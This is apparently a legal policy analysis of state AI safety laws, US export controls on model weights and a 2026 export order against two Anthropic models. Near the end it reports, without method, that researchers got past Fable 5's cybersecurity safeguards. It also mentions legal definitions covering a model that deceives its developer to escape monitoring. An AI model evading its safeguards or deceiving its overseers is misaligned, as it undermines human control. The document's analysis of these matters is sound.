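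The text does not mention compute used to generate synthetic training data. The European Commission counts that compute when the data is private. The text also does not add the compute used to train a stronger model whose outputs a developer uses for distillation, so only the compute from the distilled model's own training counts.

A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, such a model and has used or intends to use that much computing power. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue from every line of business counts, so a small AI laboratory owned by a large retail group would qualify as large. An independent laboratory that gives its models away and earns little from services would not, even if its model were among the strongest in the world. The revenue threshold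 can therefore favour open developers, though the law does not distinguish between open and closed models.

SB 53 has no clause on open weights, but its definition of "deploy" clearly covers publishing them. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other ...", and publishing the weights allows all four. Sharing a model mainly so that the recipient can develop or evaluate it does not count, so a developer can give the weights to outside testers before deployment. The law mentions the "open-source community" once, in a list of groups whose views the state's Department of Technology must consider when it recommends changes to the definitions, due by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

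The legislature also found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then need further legislation. Many open-weight models fall into one of these two groups.

### What an open developer must do in California

Suppose a Californian company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains an open-weight model called Rowan with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. Under SB 53 it has to do the following:

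1. It publishes a safety framework and follows it. The framework covers ten subjects, among them how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights from theft.
2. While staff use Rowan inside the company, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months.
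3. On or before the day it posts the weights, it publishes a transparency report. This gives the company's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and conditions of use. It also summarises the risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps taken under the framework.
4. After release, it reports any critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.
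5. It reviews the framework every year, and publishes any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

If Rowan's developer had only $40 million in revenue, it would not need a framework or risk summaries. It would still have to publish the basic facts in the transparency report, report incidents and avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Most of those facts would normally go in a model card, the document developers usually post with a model, and the law accepts a model card in place of a separate report.

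Companies of both sizes must also protect employees who work on safety incidents and report serious dangers. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports.

California's law sets a maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. A small company that published Rowan without a transparency report would break the law but would not face that fine. If the company punished an employee for reporting a danger, however, the employee could sue.

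### New York and the lost distillation clause

New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with lawmakers. She signed those amendments on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They replaced nearly everything in the first version.

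The New York State Senate version titled *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) treated a distilled model as a frontier model if its developer had spent more than $5 million on computing for it and had distilled it from a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. This could have covered open-weight models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, but its effect was limited because the duties fell only on companies that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million to distil one model would have had no duties. State officials would also have had to prove where the training data came from.

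The amended text, which the New York State Senate (2026) published as bill S8828, removed the clause. It uses California's definition of a frontier model and does not mention distillation. It also dropped the first version's ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Articles about RAISE from 2025 often describe both provisions, but neither will apply when the act takes effect.

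For Rowan's developer, the New York framework and transparency report will be much the same as California's, but the New York law differs in three more important ways. Incident reports are due within 72 hours of when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with their names, addresses, main owners and contact persons before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and they share the cost of the office that receives it. That office, within the Department of Financial Services, can write further rules on reporting and publication, so it could one day ask for information specific to open releases.

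New York's act exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. A team at one of these universities that published a very large open model as part of its research would have no duties under the act. California's law has no matching exemption.

### Illinois and outside audits

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says it follows the same template as the other two laws but adds a requirement for independent audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that most of the law takes effect in January 2027 and the audit requirement in 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also delays the safety framework until 2028, so in the first year a large developer's new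 duties in Illinois are mainly a disclosure statement, a report with each new model and incident reports.

| Point | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Enacted; starts in January 2027 and January 2028 |
| Safety framework, large developers | Required now | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
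| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement, large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Annual outside audit, large developers | None | None | From January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for most violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The auditor must have no financial ties to the developer and must be able to see unredacted documents. It checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework and transparency duties, and examines the developer's internal controls. The law doesn't require the auditor to decide whether the model is safe to release. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

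An audit can therefore find that Rowan's developer skipped a test it had promised to run, but if the audit comes months after the release, the weights are already public. The law also requires developers to keep the audit report for as long as a model "is deployed plus 5 years". It doesn't define when an open-weight model's deployment ends, for example if the developer has deleted its own upload but other sites still offer the file.

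### How the same duties work on open weights

Once a company publishes its weights, some of the duties in the three laws become lighter and others lose much of their purpose.

The frameworks have to cover the security of "unreleased model weights", so this duty ends for Rowan on release day, as it would under the EU's Code of Practice. The laws require protection only against theft, although deliberate publication gives strangers the same abilities as theft by a criminal group would.

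Developers can report only the incidents they know about, and Rowan's developer cannot see how people use private copies. All three laws require a large developer to describe in its framework how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and to follow that framework, but they let the developer choose the method. It could commit to following press reports and reading messages from users, do both, and still learn very little. The shorter reporting deadline in New York and Illinois has no effect on incidents the developer never learns about.

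Parts of the definition of a critical safety incident also fit open weights poorly. The definition covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, or unauthorised modification of them, that leads to death or injury. If Rowan has an MIT licence, everyone has permission to modify it, so a person who removes the safeguards and causes a death may not have done anything "unauthorised" to the weights. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls or monitoring. It would not cover a bank's private copy of Rowan that deceived the bank's staff, because the developer was not deceived and was not monitoring the copy.

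The remaining definitions include catastrophic harm that has already happened. In all three laws, this means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. If a gang closely directed a copy of Rowan through a cyberattack, the attack might therefore fall outside the definition, however much damage it did. The same gap exists for closed models.

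When Governor Hochul signed the New York law, she issued an approval memo that addressed what developers may not know. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the memo, which allows an incident report about a model modified by an unaffiliated third party to describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. The amended act does not contain that sentence. This may matter little in practice, because the act requires only a date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident was linked to internal use of a frontier model. A developer can still add that it cannot see what the user did.

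The laws differ most from SB 1047 in how they treat modification by others. In California and New York, a person is a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations themselves. A start-up that uses 10^22 operations to remove Rowan's safeguards and reposts the model has no duties under either law. Rowan's developer does not have to publish a new report either, because it did not make or deploy the altered version. Illinois uses slightly looser wording. It defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model with computing power that meets the threshold, and the threshold counts the original training run. On a strict reading, a large bank in Chicago that fine-tuned Rowan for its own use could become a large frontier developer and need an annual audit. The more natural reading is that the person must supply the computing power, as in the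 other two states.

The original developer cannot entirely ignore modification, because catastrophic risk includes the risk that the developer's deployment of a model will materially contribute to a disaster, and deployment includes making the model available for modification. A risk assessment that tested Rowan only with its safeguards in place would arguably leave out a use that the company had invited. If the company told the public that these safeguards would prevent misuse, knowing that users could easily remove them, it might also break the rule against misleading statements. But the laws do not prescribe a particular test, so large developers mostly decide for themselves how hard to try to break their own safeguards.

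All three laws exclude harm from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form, but only if the source is not a foundation model. The exclusion therefore does not apply if Rowan gives expert help with a pathogen that another open-weight model already provides.

### Whether these laws are a brake

None of the three laws lets a state official stop a release because a model is too dangerous. SB 1047 and the first version of RAISE would in effect have allowed this, because they banned releases that carried an unreasonable risk and the Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction. The laws that replaced them penalize developers for failing to publish or report what the law requires, making false statements, or not following their own frameworks.

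That last duty can weakly limit the release of weights, though the company sets the limit itself. If Rowan's developer has promised in its framework not to publish weights above a certain level of danger, it breaks the law by publishing them anyway. But it can rewrite the promise, and California gives it up to 30 days after a change to publish the new text and its reasons, by which time the weights may already be public.

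The fines are also small next to the cost of training a leading model. SB 1047 would have capped penalties for the most serious violations at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For a model that used $200 million of computing power, the caps would have been $20 million and $60 million. The first version of New York's law set its caps at $10 million and $30 million.

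New York and Illinois forbid large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers who owns the company and whom to contact, and neither law makes it depend on a safety test. A developer that fails to file pays $1,000 a day plus its unpaid share of the office's costs.

Disclosure can still slow a release indirectly. A company that must publish its risk assessments may delay a model whose results would embarrass it, and an employee who knows the law protects them may speak up. This pressure can stop an open release only if it comes before the weights are published, but the laws let a developer publish its report at the same time.

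The laws therefore give customers little reason to switch from closed models to open ones. They take no model off the market, and the cost of a framework and an audit is minor for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A company also gains nothing under these laws by publishing its weights, since it would have to file the same reports. Bills in Congress could override the state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

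### Chinese developers and downloads

Suppose Rowan's developer is based in Hangzhou and has no office, staff or assets in the United States, but people in New York download its weights from a public site. The RAISE Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. Offering the weights to New Yorkers arguably deploys Rowan there, and once a company in Manhattan runs a copy, the model is also operating there. On this reading, the developer must file reports even though it did nothing in New York. Illinois's filing duty covers similar activities, while SB 53 has no clause on its geographical reach. The $500 million revenue threshold is not limited to American revenue, so a large Chinese group could meet it through sales in China.

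The duty would be hard to enforce against a foreign developer that only releases weights. An American court can generally hear a case against a foreign company only if that company has directed business at the state or has other real ties to it. Selling API access to Californian customers creates such a tie, but a developer that only posts a file for the whole world can argue that it has none. Even if the Attorney General won, the state would be unlikely to collect the penalty. Officials would also have to prove that the model was above the threshold, which they could not do from the weights alone.

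American companies that host such a model are easier to reach, but the main duties do not apply to them. A cloud company that offers Rowan to paying customers doesn't have to publish a risk assessment or report an incident, because it has not trained a frontier model. The New York and Illinois penalty clauses for unfiled disclosure statements are less clear. Under both, "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current filing may have to pay. Read alone, this could cover a host that runs a model whose Chinese developer never filed. But the same sections require only large frontier developers to file, and the daily penalty is for failing to file as required, so a host would have a strong defence. New York's new office could try to extend the law to hosts by regulation, though a host could then argue in court that the office had gone beyond the act.

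## The 2025 US AI diffusion rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that controlled the weights of the strongest closed models but not published weights. The Trump administration never enforced it, and the Commerce Department formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. The rule still matters because it linked the treatment of closed models to the strength of open ones, and because it left unsettled whether the US government could stop someone from publishing weights.

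### Control category 4E091

The US Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of controlled items, and an item's code on the list helps determine whether exporting it requires a licence. The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added the code 4E091 for the weights of AI models trained with 10^26 or more operations. The law firm Steptoe describes this as the first export control on AI model weights. Most of the rule dealt with advanced chips.

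The count included the main training run and all later training, but not collecting or selecting data. A technical note derives the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. In a simple model with N weights, processing one token takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2N operations. Working backwards through the model to find how each weight should change takes another 4N. The total is 6N operations per token, or 6ND for a training set of D tokens.

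The Bureau counted distillation more strictly than the EU or California does. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent on generating that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it. For example, suppose a company trains a small model with 2 × 10^25 operations, a third of them on unpublished outputs from a closed model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train. The total is at least 1.4 × 10^26, so the small model comes under 4E091. The rule thus gave developers a reason to distil from open-weight models, because with one of the same size the company would have counted only its own 2 × 10^25 operations and those spent on generating the data.

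### Who could receive controlled weights

A company needed a licence to send 4E091 weights from the United States to any other country, to move them between any two foreign countries, or to pass them to a new user within any foreign country. Officials were to presume denial if the recipient or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 listed partners. The list appears in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, a copy of the regulatory text in a database of AI laws. It includes Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and the United Kingdom, but only ten members of the EU. India, Brazil, Israel and Poland are not on it.

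The Bureau of Industry and Security gave two reasons for this strictness. A single leak could do extreme damage, since a terrorist group that obtained the weights might have permanent access to the model's full abilities. Weights are also easy to copy, so one leak could lead to many more.

Under an exception, recipients headquartered in the listed countries needed no licence. They could keep the weights at home or in most other countries, but not in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Their data centres had to meet detailed security conditions. For instance, they had to store the weights on devices that no other organisation used and limit how fast data could leave through each interface, so that a thief couldn't copy the whole file.

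The rule also covered the weights of a foreign model above the threshold if the developer had trained it on advanced chips subject to US export rules. For example, a company in Abu Dhabi that trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations on Nvidia's data-centre chips would have needed an American licence to send the weights to Egypt, or even to another company in Abu Dhabi. Fine-tuning the model afterwards on other chips would not have removed this requirement.

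The rule placed no new restrictions on API access, because the Bureau wanted foreign customers to be able to use the strongest models without holding the weights. China's draft export controls would likewise cover weights but not API access. In June 2026, however, the US Commerce Department restricted access to two Anthropic models that the company hosted in the United States.

### Two exclusions based on published weights

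The notes to 4E091 excluded all published weights, however much compute their developers had used. They also excluded some closed models, using a threshold that could rise. A closed model was free of control if its developer had used fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one. The rule measured capability by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, and assumed that the training would use the most efficient published methods. Because the category itself began at 10^26, the effective threshold was

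T = max(10^26, C)

where C is the number of operations needed to match the best published model.

Suppose a company has a closed model called Hazel, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and another developer later publishes the weights of a model called Elm. The table shows how Hazel's status depends on Elm.

| Situation | C | T | Hazel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Elm, when anyone could match the best published model with 6 × 10^25 operations | 6 × 10^25 | 10^26 | Controlled |
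| The developer publishes Elm, trained efficiently with 3 × 10^26 operations | 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | Not controlled |
| Researchers then find a way to match Elm with half the compute | Stays at 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | Not controlled |
| Instead, Elm's developer used 3 × 10^26 operations wastefully, and published methods could match it with 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Controlled |

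The third row follows from a provision in the notes that C should not fall when training methods improve. The Bureau included it to give exporters certainty, but it also meant that the threshold could only rise and that a single release could permanently raise it for every closed lab. Elm's developer could be in any country, including China.

The reasoning behind this exclusion was that nobody would steal a closed model when a stronger one was free to download. But the rule compared models by operations rather than abilities. If Hazel's developer had used secret methods to make it much stronger than Elm, Hazel would still have become exempt from control once T passed 2 × 10^26. The Bureau itself pointed out that closed labs had such methods. The exclusion could therefore have exempted the kind of model that the rule was meant to control.

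The test would also have been difficult to apply, because it required an estimate of how much compute it would take to reproduce another company's model. Exporters could classify their own models using official guidance or ask the Bureau to do it. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, a law firm's summary of the rule, recommends asking the Bureau if the comparison is too difficult.

The rule also let a company train an open-weight model further and keep the result private without bringing it under 4E091, provided the extra training took no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of C, whichever was higher. (The introduction to the rule gives the fixed figure as 2 × 10^25, but the note to the list entry gives 2.5 × 10^25.) If C was 3 × 10^26, the company could use up to 7.5 × 10^25 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes.

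### Why the department left open weights out

The Bureau of Industry and Security described the decision as consistent with its general practice, and cited the 2024 report on open weights by NTIA, its sister agency in the Commerce Department. It also justified the decision by the state of open-weight models at the time, saying that it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations and that the strongest were weaker than the strongest closed models. It attributed this gap partly to open developers using less compute and partly to closed labs having better methods that they kept to themselves.

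The Bureau also judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks "for now". Small research groups could use open weights to study safety and develop defences against cyberattacks. Small companies could build products that needed expertise the leading labs lacked, and the Bureau noted that many of the best translation applications had been built this way. Governments and independent researchers could examine the models for dangers.

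These reasons are hard to reconcile with the case for controlling closed weights if a published model is equally capable, because someone who downloads it gains the same abilities as someone who steals a closed model. The Bureau's answer depended on open models being weaker, and it promised to keep monitoring the risks and consider action if they grew. Its judgement was about the models of January 2025 and becomes less convincing as the gap between open and closed models narrows.

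Reddie (2026) offers a more practical explanation in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, which is that nobody can contain a model's distribution once its weights are public. This is true of released models, but it doesn't explain why a government would not require permission before release.

### The "published" exclusion in export law

Published material fell outside the Export Administration Regulations long before 4E091 existed. Under section 734.7, unclassified software or technology counts as published once its owner has made it available to the public without restricting how people pass it on. The owner can do this by posting it on a public website, placing it in a public library or distributing it at an open conference, and normally doesn't need a licence.

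Unlike the EU's licence test, this test concerns redistribution, not use. Kimi K3's revenue clause rules out the EU exemption, but Moonshot lets people pass the weights on, so the model probably counts as published under US export law. A model would not count if its developer gave it only to approved researchers who were not allowed to share it, however many of them had it.

The department has made exceptions to this exclusion before, including one for encryption. In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition, and people needed a licence to export it even if they gave it away. The State Department allowed Philip Karn, an engineer, to export a book containing encryption source code, the human-readable form of a program, but required a licence for a disk containing the same code. A federal court in Washington rejected his challenge to the decision in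 1996. The government relaxed the rules in 2000. Developers can now publish encryption source code freely, but those who use non-standard cryptography must notify the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency.

In 2020 the department added an exception for certain gun files. A file that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make the frame or receiver of a firearm stays under export control even after someone posts it online. Weights are more like these files than like a textbook, because a computer can run them without anyone understanding them.

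### Whether the government could control publication

The department could try the same approach with weights by amending section 734.7 so that models above a set level remained controlled after publication. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the department to issue such a rule without first asking for public comment, as it did with the diffusion rule.

However, the act does not permit controls on items that are exempt under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, an older law that protects exports of "information or informational materials". Congress wrote that exemption with books, films and recordings in mind and left room for some security controls, so it is uncertain whether the exemption protects model weights. Sanctions law is another possible way to restrict a model, according to a Harvard Law Review blog essay, but most US sanctions rest on the same emergency law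 and are subject to the same exemption. Congress could remove this obstacle by passing a new statute that named model weights.

Any such control, whether from the department or from Congress, would also have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The closest cases concern computer code:

- In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that the licensing scheme for encryption source code was an unlawful restraint on speech before publication. Officials had almost unlimited discretion, and applicants lacked firm deadlines and proper access to the courts. The full court then withdrew the ruling in order to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the judges could decide again.
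- In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that the government may have more room to regulate code because code also does things.
- In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. It accepted that the program was speech, but found that the order was aimed at what the program did.

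None of these cases involved weights. The argument for treating weights as speech is that publishing them communicates a scientific result, which other researchers can study, test and build on, so restricting publication would restrict the spread of information. The argument against is that people cannot read a trillion numbers. The *Bernstein* panel stressed that it was not treating all software as expressive, and it relied on the fact that people read and write source code to share ideas. Weights are closer to the machine-readable version of a program, which the panel did not rule on.

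Even if weights are speech, a court would probably follow *Corley* and ask whether the law targets what the model can do. If so, the government would need to show that the law serves an important interest, such as preventing biological attacks, and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. It would have a strong case for restricting a model that had been shown to give expert help with a weapon. Its case would be weaker if it relied only on a compute threshold, which is a poor indicator of what a particular model can do. It would also be weaker if a developer abroad had already published an equally capable model, because the restriction would then prevent little harm.

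The procedure would also matter. A licensing scheme with an open-ended presumption of denial, like the one for closed weights under 4E091, would invite the objections that succeeded before the *Bernstein* panel. The Export Control Reform Act would weaken the government's defense further because it limits the courts' ordinary review of licensing decisions. A narrow law passed by Congress would be easier to defend if it defined the danger, set a short deadline for officials and provided a right of appeal. The department could probably defend a narrow rule too, but not a broad one that depended on officials' discretion.

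### From non-enforcement to rescission

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) notes that the department promised a replacement and, on the same day, issued guidance that could require licences for some AI-related transactions.

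The announcement did not change the regulations because, as the law firm Baker McKenzie pointed out soon afterwards, the department had not yet published a formal notice. The regulations still included 4E091 for another year and a half, although officials had instructions not to enforce it. Some later accounts, including the Harvard Law Review essay, nevertheless treat the rule as rescinded from May 2025.

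On 12 May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the diffusion rule was still legally in effect on that date. The regulations still contained a worldwide licence requirement for model weights, although the government had publicly promised not to enforce it.

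The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally rescinded the regulations that implemented the diffusion rule, including 4E091. Its main new measures concern chips, not weights. It is an interim final rule, so it is already in force while the Bureau takes comments until mid-January 2027.

Foreign data centres now face licence requirements for advanced chips if they remotely supply significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based there, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient belongs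 to an American company and the exporter files reports.

The new rule could therefore affect open-weight models even though it does not regulate their release. A Chinese developer that rents American chips in Malaysia to train an open-weight model may lose access to them, even if it plans to publish the weights. Chinese models that are already public remain as easy to download as before.

### Whether the rule would have encouraged open release

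Nobody enforced the rule, so there is no record of how developers would have responded. Under its text, 4E091 did not apply to published weights, so a company that posted its weights no longer had to consider where they went, how foreign data centres stored them or who owned the companies that used them. Validated data-centre operators, which the Bureau had approved to receive large numbers of chips, were also free to publish. Their security conditions ended with a clause, reproduced by AGORA, saying that nothing in them would prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

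Publishing their weights to avoid the rule would rarely have made sense for the leading American labs, because they would have given up most of what made their models valuable. Complying would have meant some security work abroad and less freedom in choosing where to host their models. The labs earned their money from API access, which the rule did not restrict, and the Bureau of Industry and Security observed that they already kept their best weights closely held.

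The incentive to publish weights would have been stronger for a company that made its money by installing models on customers' own computers. Under the rule, it could not count on selling a model above the threshold to a bank in India or a ministry in Brazil, but it could have published the weights and charged for installation and support. A developer in an unlisted country that trained on American chips would have had even more reason to publish, because otherwise it would have needed an American licence to share its own model with a neighbouring company. But the rule's limits on chip exports would have made it hard for many such developers to train a model that large.

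The floating threshold might also have given closed labs a reason to welcome, or at least not oppose, the release of strong open models by others. Elm's release, for example, would have helped Hazel's developer if it wanted to send Hazel's weights to customers in unlisted countries. The developer could not easily have raised the threshold above 2 × 10^26 itself, because it would have had to publish a model that took more compute to match than Hazel had used.

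The rule would probably have affected customers more than developers. A hospital in Poland that wanted to run a model on its own machines would have had little chance of getting the weights of a controlled closed model, but it could have downloaded any open one. Few closed labs offered their best weights to such customers anyway, so few customers would have switched to open models because of the rule. The rule did not limit how strong a model an American lab could train or offer through an API, so it would have given open developers little chance to overtake the closed labs at the frontier.

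## The June 2026 US export order against two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both models down worldwide, and the department lifted the order 18 days later. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that the order was the first export control aimed at specific AI models. It is also one of the few actual restrictions on a frontier model, so it offers some evidence on whether customers turn to open-weight models when they lose access to a closed one.

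### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that blocked many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

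The order arrived on the evening of Friday 12 June in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Its main requirement was a licence for any transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. Lutnick gave no reasons and threatened civil and criminal penalties.

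The order left Americans free to use both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company cut off access for everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

On 26 June Lutnick eased the order for Mythos 5. The second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let listed organisations use the model without a licence. It also lifted the licence requirement for foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed under the original order, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

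A third letter, dated 30 June, ended the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter, which Anthropic had trained to block the reported security problem in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models for testing, report serious weaknesses quickly, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a shared industry standard. It presented these as its own commitments, but they probably helped to end the order, since Lutnick had already mentioned a promise to cooperate on standards and releases when he eased it.

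### The government's account and Anthropic's

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The government's account comes mainly from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports what Sacks said soon after the order, and S&P Global (2026) reports Kessler's July testimony to a House committee. Anthropic gave its account in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) and added test results when the models became available again.

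| Point | Government | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How serious the weakness was | Sacks said it could make a cyber weapon operable | It exposed a few software flaws that weaker models could also find |
| What happened before the order | Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and it refused | Officials gave only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness |
| Why the department acted | Kessler said it had evaluated the risks of spreading the model and had not relied on a phone call | Officials had probably misunderstood the finding |
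| What should happen in future | Companies should cooperate under the president's June executive order, or the bureau has tools to limit their models | The government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set by law |

Outsiders can't easily judge how serious the weakness was. Kessler did not describe what the evaluation found, and said a different part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assesses models. Anthropic says researchers from this centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, but this is the company's summary of their view.

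In one test, Anthropic gave the same tasks to several weaker models, including Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws and produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. If so, the department took a closed model off the market over an ability that a freely downloadable model already had. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability, and whether the department had tested all models against the same standard.

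The test does not show that Kimi K2.7 was as dangerous as Fable 5. It covered only what the Amazon researchers had extracted from Fable 5, and officials may have worried that a better method would extract more. Anthropic considers Fable 5's underlying model better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws.

### The "is informed" letter

The Bureau of Industry and Security normally controls a technology by adding it to a public list, as it did with model weights in category 4E091. It can act faster by sending one company a private "is informed" letter requiring a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies at once, without public comment. The bureau had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told the committee that the letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

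Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the bureau require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

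Neither the rule on military intelligence nor the provision on emerging technologies fits the order neatly. The first concerns particular countries, but the order applied worldwide, to ordinary users as well as intelligence agents. The second requires an interagency process and public notice, and the House members asked whether the department had followed these requirements. The department could answer that Fable 5's reported abilities would interest any hostile intelligence service, and that nobody can tell who is behind a foreign account. That would justify concern about users outside the listed countries, but it hardly explains why nothing short of a worldwide ban would work.

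### Why published weights would have escaped

The letter worked within hours because Anthropic controlled every running copy of Fable 5. Customers who reached the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft also lost access.

If the Californian developer of Rowan, the invented open-weight model, had received the same letter three days after posting its weights, other people would have kept their copies, as they would after a recall under the EU's AI Act. The letter would not have bound any of them, and although the bureau could have written to each large American host, it could not have written to companies abroad that it could not identify.

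Such letters would also have had a weak legal basis. Section 744.22(b) applies only to items subject to the export regulations, and published material generally is not. An American host that offered Rowan to a customer in Brazil could therefore argue that it needed no license. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic might have claimed the same exclusion for Fable 5, but that claim seems doubtful because Anthropic's customers never receive the weights or permission to share them.

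As a result, a user in Toronto could not send a question to Fable 5 but could download an open-weight model of any strength. The department would have had a better chance of stopping Rowan while the weights were still private. However, an order against publication would raise the free-speech questions that courts faced over encryption code.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

When someone abroad uses Fable 5, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only text crosses the border. Reddie describes this as access to a capability without possession of the technology. The department's authority depended on whether such access counts as an export. Lawyers have examined three things the government might claim to control.

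Export rules apply most easily to the model weights. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, so giving a French engineer at Anthropic direct access to the weights could count as an export to France. A control on weights alone would not affect ordinary customers, but Rozenshtein warns that it could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

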